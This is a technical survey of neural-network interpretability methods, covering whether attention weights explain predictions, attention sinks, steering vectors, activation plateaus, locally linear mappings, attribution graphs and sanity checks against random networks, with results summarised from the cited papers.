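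They proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. This hardly affected performance on two news datasets. On AG News, for example, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They excluded both datasets from the debate because attention weights can't explain much if the model doesn't need attention for the task. The second test trains the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. They varied little for short film reviews but a great deal for patients without diabetes, so finding different weights for those patients is less surprising.

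For the third test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The fourth trains a whole model to match the original's predictions with different weights. Such models exist. On IMDB, one matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, although they were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found text by text. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave weights from this kind of model to the simpler one, it usually did badly:

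| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The F1 scores show that the original weights pick out words that are informative about the right answer. They don't establish that the BiLSTM used those words, because a word can be informative without being used.

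The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace accepted that gradients aren't the ground truth about importance, that the model might never produce their alternative attention weights, and that a prediction can have several valid explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that models with different attention weights can make similar predictions, and said this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. They thought attention could still provide a plausible explanation.

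### Why the shuffling changed so little

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found a likely reason. In these models the output layer is linear in the average, apart from a constant $b$. Since the weights sum to one,

$$W \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(W h_t + b)$$

The model's score is therefore a weighted average of the scores it would give if all the attention fell on a single position. If every position would give nearly the same score, the weights make little difference, and this is roughly what they found. On AG News, putting all the weight on one position gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887, whichever word was there, because the BiLSTM had already spread information about the class across the whole text.

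They then added a penalty during training that kept each $h_t$ close to its own word's embedding. The average probability from a single position fell to 0.615, and predictions came to depend much more on the weights. Shuffling the weights on IMDB now lowered the F1 score by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 before. The penalty itself lowered the score by only about one point. In a preliminary test, ordinary models with more recurrent layers, and so more mixing, depended less on the weights. With three layers, shuffling lowered the score by 1.4 points.

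These experiments support the diagnosis because they change the first premise directly and the result changes with it. The weights matter more after the penalty, but the highest-weighted word may still not be the one the model relied on, and Tutek and Šnajder say their fix isn't foolproof.

### Large weights on small vectors

In a transformer, position $j$ adds $a_{ij}\, W_O v_j$ to a head's output at position $i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $W_O v_j$ is a vector. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5. The first adds a vector of length 0.09 and the second adds one of length 0.5, although an attention map shows the first as nine times more important.

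Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole product, $\lVert a_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$. They tested it on BERT, an early transformer. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. For separators, the weight and the length of the vector it multiplies had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two tended to cancel and the separators contributed little. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors, which wasn't visible from the weights alone.

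Both measures were used to match each English word with its German source in a German-to-English translation model. At the best layer, the error rate against human matches was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. The lengths therefore gave more plausible matches, but this doesn't show that they better reflect which words the model relied on.

Vector length can also mislead, because it doesn't show when contributions cancel. If two positions add $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, both look important, but their sum is zero. Lengths and attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the highest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer, as it should if that input supported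 the answer. Confidence rose instead in 31% of cases on restaurant and shop reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images. Scores based on vector length were also among the worst in this test.

When Liu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative, the sign was wrong in only 2%, 3% and 6% of cases. The gradient measures how the prediction responds to a change in the weight, so it adds information about the rest of the network that the weight alone lacks.

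### Different weights with the same output

The architecture also provides an argument against attention maps. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that on long texts a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights. For example, if a head's value vectors have one entry each and three words have the values 0, 1 and 2, equal weights give an output of 1, but so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

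In general, let $n$ be the number of positions and $d_v$ the length of the value vectors. To change the weights by amounts $\delta_j$ without changing the output or the total weight, we need

$$\sum_j \delta_j\, W_O v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

These conditions amount to at most $d_v + 1$ independent equations in $n$ unknowns. If $n > d_v + 1$, they always have a nonzero solution. Softmax makes every weight positive, so adding a small enough multiple of this solution keeps them all positive. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so the result applies to any text of more than 65 tokens.

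Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and examining the rest, which they called effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on the separator token, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by a different method. But effective attention need not be positive or sum to one, and on texts of 64 tokens or fewer it is usually identical to the raw weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that remains a set of probabilities.

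The proof is correct but easy to overinterpret. It rules out the idea that the output must have come from the particular words in the map, since other mixtures of the same vectors would have given the same result. On any given run, though, the model computed one set of weights, and anyone can record it. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how the model produces the weights. The queries and keys limit which weights a head can produce, so some of the alternatives may be impossible. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no model had learned.

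### Attention to a token with no content

In many language models, most of the attention goes to a token that contains no information about the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the special token that marks the beginning of the prompt. The causal mask prevents the vectors at that position from depending on later tokens, so they are the same for every prompt. This token received an average weight of at least 0.8 from 46% of the heads in the 8B version and 78% in the 405B version.

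A common explanation for attention sinks, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), is that softmax has to place its weight somewhere even when no position is relevant. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple task in which the model should act only at a trigger token. At every other token, a softmax head must put nearly all its weight on the first token to do the task well. A model using a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one learned the task without doing this. Softmax weights look like shares of importance because they sum to one, but that constraint also forces some of them to be misleading.

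The first token's value vector is usually small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that both its keys and its values were much shorter than those of other tokens. If we treat the value as zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) does, the head's output becomes

$$\mathrm{head}_i \approx (1 - a_{i1})\; W_O \sum_{j \ge 2} \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}\, v_j$$

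The more weight an attention head puts on the first token, the less it takes from the other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

Leaving the first token out of a map and rescaling the other weights can be more misleading than keeping it in. If a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token and 0.04 to "bank", the rescaled map shows "bank" at 0.8, even though the head is nearly inactive.

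Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn to attend heavily to the first token because this stops information from different tokens from mixing too much. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the first token. But removing it may also have damaged the model in other ways. In a small model trained with that token always first, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Their training experiments are better evidence, because the theory predicted the result. Models trained on longer texts, which involve more mixing, gave more attention to the first token, and models trained on texts of 128 tokens gave it hardly any.

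The first token therefore makes interventions, as well as attention maps, harder to interpret. Deleting it can badly degrade the model's output even if the model didn't use it as a source of information about the prompt.

### What a position holds in later layers

The first premise is also doubtful in transformers, because every attention layer moves information between positions. Brunner and colleagues measured how sensitive each vector in BERT was to each input word. After the first layer, the word at the vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity. After the last layer it accounted for 10.7%, and for about 30% of tokens another word accounted for more. A learned linear map could still identify the original word from the last layer's vector 93% of the time, so a vector can identify its word even when most of its information comes from other positions.

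Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Explain't*) planned to use attention maps to study how language models represent relations such as the one between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They gave up on the maps after testing the method's assumptions. By the middle layers, the vector at each position was much less similar to the embedding of its original token. The maps also looked linguistically structured even after the team shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the scores used to compute the attention weights or swapped positions.

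If an attention map looks equally sensible when the input is nonsense, looking sensible is not evidence that the map is right. But Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the attention results in a few sentences and give no figures, so we can't tell how much structure survived or how they judged it. Their first result is also weaker than they suggest. Similarity to the original embedding can fall because the model has moved the word's identity to different directions, and Brunner and colleagues' linear map recovered the identity in that situation. The stronger objection is that the vector contains a great deal besides its word.

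If an attention map shows the last position attending strongly to "Jordan" in the basketball example, the head may be copying the sport, the city or something about an earlier word. The weight is the same in each case. The third premise fails for the same reason. Once an early head has copied a word's information to another position, later heads can use it without attending to the word itself, so a low weight in the later layers doesn't show that the model ignored the word.

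### Fitting attention to the effects of deletion

Attention weights can still help predict which parts of a prompt matter if researchers calibrate them first. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to identify which earlier sentences or words led a language model to write a given passage. They counted a sentence or word as influential if removing it made the passage less probable. Averaging the attention over all heads had worked for some models but had been highly inaccurate for others.

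Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

$$\text{score}_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar{a}_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the passage. To find the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, they delete random sets of sources from training examples and fit the scores to the changes in probability. They do this once per model, so new passages need no deletions.

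An example shows why the heads need different coefficients. When Phi-3.5-mini was asked for a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report, it answered 21 yards and listed the distances of all three of his field goals. One head in layer 19 attended to exactly those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. All three heads use their weights to compute an average in the same way, so the architecture gives no reason to prefer the first head.

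Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 predicts the effects of deletion about as well as methods that run many deletions for every passage. When they used it to cut unimportant text from a question's context, the models answered better. The deletions provide good evidence for calibrated attention. However, the method assumes that the effects of removing several sources roughly add up. This assumption can fail when two sentences both state the answer, because deleting either one may not change the model's response even though deleting both does.

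*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. It uses the attention from each head to each image region to predict what would happen if the model couldn't attend to that region. The researchers fitted this predictor only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it may be less reliable on mistakes, which are often what people most want to explain.

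Without any calibration, an attention weight shows only what share of a head's weighted average came from a given position on a given run. That is enough to establish, for instance, that a head usually attends to the previous token. To claim that the information from a position affected the output, a researcher has to make a change that tests that particular claim. Setting one head's weight on a position to zero tests whether the output depended on that connection, while deleting the word from the text tests whether it depended on the word through any connection.

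## Whether the rest of the network can be treated as linear

An attention map covers a single step and does not show what the later layers do with the result. To account for those layers, researchers using several other tools treat everything after a chosen point as a linear map.

Suppose the residual stream holds one number $h$, and a layer adds $4\max(0, h-1)$ to it. At $h = 0.5$ the layer adds nothing, so the output is 0.5. If we add 0.4 to $h$, the output rises by 0.4. If we add 1.0 instead, $h$ becomes 1.5, the layer adds 2, and the output rises by 3.0. A linear map fitted to the first change predicts a rise of only 1.0 for the second.

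Hewitt makes the same point for a whole transformer, but the derivation can't give the size of the error in a trained model. That error depends on the weights and on the size of the change, so researchers have to measure it.

### How reliably steering vectors work

With a steering vector $v$, a researcher changes the residual stream at one layer from $h$ to

$$h' = c\,h + \alpha v$$

Usually $c = 1$, which adds the vector to the stream. With $c = 0$, the vector replaces the stream.

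Besides DoLa, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested one method of each kind. Both start from prompts containing several examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on these prompts, and the researcher adds it to the stream on a new prompt. A task vector is the whole stream at one layer, and it replaces the stream on the new prompt. If the vector captures the task, the model should name the capital of a new country without seeing any examples.

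The team tried 11 tasks on models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
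| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The figures for the best settings are biased upward, because the team picked those settings for each pair after seeing the results. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Function vectors also rest on the assumption that a few heads carry the task. For capitals in Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The team found no pattern in the models' designs, including number of layers and activation function, that explained which models were hard to steer.

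These failures may occur because the vector does not contain the task, or because the later layers do not respond to it as hoped. Researchers need to vary the vector's strength to study the response itself. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted curves to the effect at different strengths and rejected a proportional, linear response. A slope measured at one strength is therefore a poor guide to the effect at another, especially when the behaviour is already close to its maximum.

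A linear assumption can still help researchers choose what to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) writes $C$ for the final normalisation and unembedding, and assumes that

$$C(h + v) \approx C(h) + C(v)$$

This leaves out the later layers. The paper scores how well the readout separates a concept at a given layer, and finds correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between this score and the effect of steering. But scores from one model predicted steering in other models almost as well, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.88. Perhaps some concepts are easier to steer in any model. If so, the correlation is weak evidence that a particular model's later layers are nearly linear.

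Other properties of the vector are less useful. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference between positive and negative examples and the quality of steering. Many steering vectors are averages of the differences between pairs of examples, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is less reliable when those differences point in different directions. In that case, a single vector would be a poor summary of them even if the later layers were perfectly linear.

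### Plateaus and very large vectors

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran a model on two prompts that differed in the last word and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, which gave vectors $A$ and $B$. They then ran the rest of the model on $A + t(B - A)$ for 50 values of $t$ between 0 and 1, which changes $A$ gradually into $B$. With "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output hardly changed at first, jumped partway through, and then hardly changed again. The flat stretches before and after the jump are called activation plateaus. With two more similar endings, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of a small Qwen2 model changed at a nearly constant rate.

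On 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly, so the plateaus come from training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work with a different method found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

The blog post *activation plateaus where and how they emerge* traces activation plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers froze the MLP outputs, but freezing the attention outputs made little difference. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost identical plateaus. The plateaus became flatter with each layer between the change and the measurement. The MLPs' derivatives peaked at the jump.

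Derivatives roughly multiply from layer to layer, so modest differences build up. Ten layers that each scale a small change by 0.8 reduce it to about 11% of its original size, while ten that each scale it by 1.3 increase it almost 14-fold. A derivative taken on a plateau can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a change that crosses the boundary. This is also a risk for the J-lens.

The direction of the change matters too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations toward different directions and recorded how far they could go before the plateau ended. They then mixed pairs of directions and fitted

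$$\left(\frac{s_1}{b_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s_2}{b_2}\right)^p = 1$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two parts of the push that ends the plateau, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the pushes needed to end it along each direction alone. If $p = 2$, the model responds to mixtures no differently than to the original directions. If $p$ is larger, a mixture needs a bigger push.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions computed from contrasting prompts, as many steering vectors are, and 2.02 for random directions. It was also above 2 for contrasting prompts in five other models. The difference is consistent but small, since an equal mixture requires a push only about 5% larger at $p = 2.3$ than at $p = 2$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that models suppress noise while staying sensitive to the features they use, but acknowledge that plateaus may have another cause, such as a mechanism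 that returns unusual activations to the normal range.

Plateaus also depend on the starting activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder and found no plateaus around them like those around real ones. An experiment that starts from an artificial activation may therefore misrepresent how the model responds to changes in a real one.

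Very large vectors cause a different problem, because normalisation limits their effect. Suppose the stream is $(3, 4)$ and we add 100 times $(1, 0)$. RMSNorm turns the result, $(103, 4)$, into about $(1.41, 0.05)$. Doubling the added vector changes this only to $(1.41, 0.03)$. Almost nothing from the prompt remains at that position, and later sublayers' outputs are too small to change the total much. Other positions are affected less, because attention heads copy from the normalised vector. A model may therefore still produce sensible text after an enormous edit, even though its response is far from linear.

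A steering vector can thus be too weak to leave the plateau, or so strong that making it stronger has no further effect. This may help explain why steering worked best within a certain range of strengths in each model Da Silva and colleagues tested.

### One exact matrix per token

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) rewrites a model's whole computation on one prompt as a linear function of the input embeddings. In many current models, every nonlinear step multiplies the input by a factor that itself depends on the input. For example, RMSNorm multiplies a vector by one over its root mean square, the Swish activation function multiplies $x$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, and an attention head multiplies the values by the attention weights.

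Golden freezes each of these factors at its value on the prompt $x^*$. This extends what Elhage and colleagues did with attention weights to models with MLPs and normalisation. The remaining steps are linear, so the final vector $y$ is

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

where $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $J_i^+(x^*)$ is that token's matrix. The method needs layers that add no constants, which many open models have. The relative error was about $10^{-3}$ with 16-bit numbers and $10^{-6}$ with 32-bit numbers. In a later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, it was below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit numbers. Since the error shrinks as the precision improves, it is almost certainly rounding, and the equation is an identity.

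However, the matrices change with the prompt. For example, when the input to Swish is $x = 1$, the frozen factor is 0.73, so the linear version is $0.73x$. At $x = 2$ the linear version predicts 1.46, but Swish gives 1.76. It is wrong even for tiny changes around $x = 1$, because the true slope there is 0.93, not 0.73. Freezing RMSNorm causes a larger error, because doubling the input doubles the frozen version's output but leaves the real output the same. The ordinary derivative gives the correct response to tiny changes, but Golden found that multiplying it by the input gave a result far from the model's output.

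Golden acknowledges that the matrices are "extremely different" a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem for language models, because real inputs are always tokens, not points between them. But swapping one token for another is usually a large change. We can't use the matrices for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" to work out what the model would have predicted if the prompt had said "Oakland" instead of "Marin".

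The same output can also have several exact decompositions. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3. If we freeze the first input, the linear version attributes the whole output of 6 to the second, and if we freeze the second, all of it is attributed to the first. The MLPs in Llama 3 multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and Golden freezes one of them. Freezing a different part would give equally exact matrices that may attribute the output differently.

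Besides checking the reconstruction, Golden found the main directions of each matrix and translated them into tokens. For the Marin prompt, the tokens included "bridge", "highway" and "exit". He also compared Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on 100 short phrases. In 21 of them, the strongest output direction in both models favoured similar common words that could come next. These results are evidence that the matrices are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

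In another test, Golden computed a middle layer's matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the stream. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". He gives one such example for each of three models and takes them as evidence that the matrix captures real meaning.

There may be a simpler explanation. Golden found that the matrices for a model's final output are often close to rank one, so they send nearly every input along the same line. If the middle-layer matrix is similar, applying it amounts to adding an ordinary steering vector for the bridge. Comparing the two would show whether the matrix contributes anything more.

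### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also freeze attention weights and normalisation divisors, but they handle the MLPs differently. The team, at Anthropic, trained a substitute for them called a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer it computes feature activations $a^\ell$ from the residual stream, and features from that layer and earlier ones together imitate the MLP's output:

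$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many active features, so only a small fraction of the millions of features are active on any token.

When the substitute replaced its MLPs, an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, the team adds error terms that restore whatever the substitute missed, which makes the match exact. Steerling-8B's leftover term serves the same purpose.

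The input to feature $t$, before its threshold, is then a sum over earlier features, embeddings and error terms:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

For an embedding or error term, $a_s$ is 1. Each term in the sum is an edge in the attribution graph. Each edge is linear in $a_s$ because the features replace the MLPs and everything between one feature and the next is either linear or frozen. Researchers can follow chains of edges to the output to trace indirect routes that direct logit attribution misses.

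Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had one route for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. The team tested this in the original model by reversing the sign of features. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

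### Testing the graphs

Some of these tests are easy to pass. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, which excites C. Ameisen and colleagues say that when attention is frozen, direct effects such as A's effect on B are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The effect on C is more informative because the change has to pass through the original model's MLPs.

When every feature in the graph was ablated on 20 prompts, the measured effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. Some of this agreement may come from direct effects that the method almost guarantees.

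A stricter test compared the effects of the same change in the original model and the linearised one, layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over further layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the linearised model gets the sizes wrong because its normalisation divisors can't adjust.

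Larger transcoders imitated the MLPs more accurately but did slightly worse on this test. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate response to changes. The team also kept attention fixed in the original model, so the test leaves out any error caused by changes in attention.

The case studies were less demanding. The team usually changed groups of features together and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. To change the model's answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values rather than to zero.

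Freezing attention also leaves some explanations out of the graph entirely. When Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally", the graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended there because "Aunt" came before the name. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter of the correct option but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945.

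Error terms can also obscure the answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features. In the example at the start of this section, the layer adds nothing at $h = 0.5$, so a graph of that run wouldn't show the layer, although adding 1.0 to $h$ would switch it on. In Haiku, features for known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off.

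### How far each guarantee extends

| Method | What is exact | Where it is exact | How to measure the error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by addition | The added vector is a term in the final sum | Any prompt and strength, with ordinary residual addition | Vary the strength and compare the effect with a straight line |
| Golden's matrices | The model's final vector | The prompt that produced the matrices | Apply the matrices to a changed prompt and compare the result with the model's real output |
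| Attribution graphs | The output and the inputs to features, once error terms are included | One prompt, with attention and divisors frozen | Make the same change in the original and linearised models and compare later layers |

The guarantee for steering covers the most cases but gives the least information about the output. The other two cover the output, but only on one prompt. Researchers have run the first and third experiments and found substantial departures from linearity in both.

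Golden doesn't report the second experiment, but it would be quick to run, since computing the matrices for an eight-token prompt takes about 10 seconds on a 3-billion-parameter model. A researcher could compute them for the Marin prompt, replace "Marin" with another place name of the same token length, and measure the error when the old matrices are used to predict the new output.

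## Whether the same argument would hold for an untrained network

A transformer's architecture is complete before training, when its weights are still random numbers, so an argument that relies only on the architecture applies just as well to an untrained network. Researchers can therefore test an interpretability method by applying it to a copy of the network with random weights. If the output is equally convincing, the output from the trained network isn't evidence of anything that network learned.

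Many of the exact results in earlier sections also hold for the copy with random weights. The shares in direct logit attribution still add up to the logit, and Golden's matrices still reproduce the final vector. But Janiak and colleagues didn't find activation plateaus in models with random weights.

### Saliency maps on random image classifiers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier relied on. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output down to the input, recomputing the maps after each step. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and clothing.

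The plain gradient and GradCAM, a relative of class activation mapping, gave very different maps once the weights were random. The maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed.

The integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The method multiplies a gradient by the pixel values, so the input remains visible whatever the gradient is, and someone looking at the map could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, lost nearly all correlation with the originals almost as soon as randomisation began.

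Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already worked out why guided backpropagation behaves this way. Take a network with one convolutional layer, which applies $N$ random filters $w_i$ to every small patch $y$ of the image. A filter is active only if $w_i \cdot y > 0$, and it affects the class score through a random weight $V_i$. Up to scaling, the patch's contribution to the map is

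$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,:\,w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i$$

The active filters all point partly toward $y$. In other directions they are random, so the average of enough filters points along $y$. Putting the patches back together gives roughly the original image, whichever class we choose. The plain gradient has $V_i$ in place of $\max(V_i, 0)$. Since $V_i$ is negative as often as positive, the terms tend to cancel, leaving noise.

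The result depends on the architecture because small patches need fewer filters. With 256 random filters, Nie and colleagues got a recognisable picture of a cat. A network that connected every pixel to each of 4,096 hidden units gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, a network of this kind did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The architecture explains why the method produces clear pictures, but that explanation doesn't involve how the network classifies images.

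Training does change the maps somewhat. In a trained VGG-16 classifier, the convolutional layers filtered out some of the background. But the map stayed almost the same when Nie and colleagues computed it for a different class, or when they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. A map can therefore depend on the weights without showing why the network made its decision.

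### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by automated interpretability. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed these scores for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

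- the model's weights before training;
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembedding kept.

As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word never had the same embedding twice.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions scored lower in the smallest models. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models, but very different for the control.

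A simple measure of complexity did separate them. For each feature, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, across the passages where it is most active. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is zero if the feature responds to only one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control's features had high entropy and poor descriptions. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had descriptions that predicted their activity.

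The descriptions of a random network's features can be misleading. One feature's three strongest examples were all the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model described the feature as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. The instructions may encourage this kind of answer if they are written as though there is something to find. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude reads a small network's weights and says what task the network performs, and the prompt always lets it answer that the weights are random.

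Random transformers may give good scores because they preserve patterns in the text. Suppose an embedding is a sum of a few directions, $x = \sum_k z_k d_k$, with most of the $z_k$ equal to zero. Multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_k z_k\, (W d_k)$$

which is again a sum of a few directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random MLPs might also create such structure from inputs that lack it. They left open which effect matters more in random transformers.

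Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to those values. A third version fixed the random weights that determine when each feature is active. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders.

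The second version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction useful for the task. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, the model tested, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Good scores for this version therefore don't show that learned directions are unnecessary.

The experiment with artificial data is easier to interpret because the true features were known. In the simplest setting, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK found three). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, so an autoencoder could reconstruct the data well whether or not it found the features.

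### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for chance matches.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. They also cite similar findings for methods that intervene on the network, including a proof that causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, can in general find a match in random networks.

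Their remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the method's score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be its scores on $B$ random networks. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, the p-value is below 0.05 only if at most four of them match the trained one.

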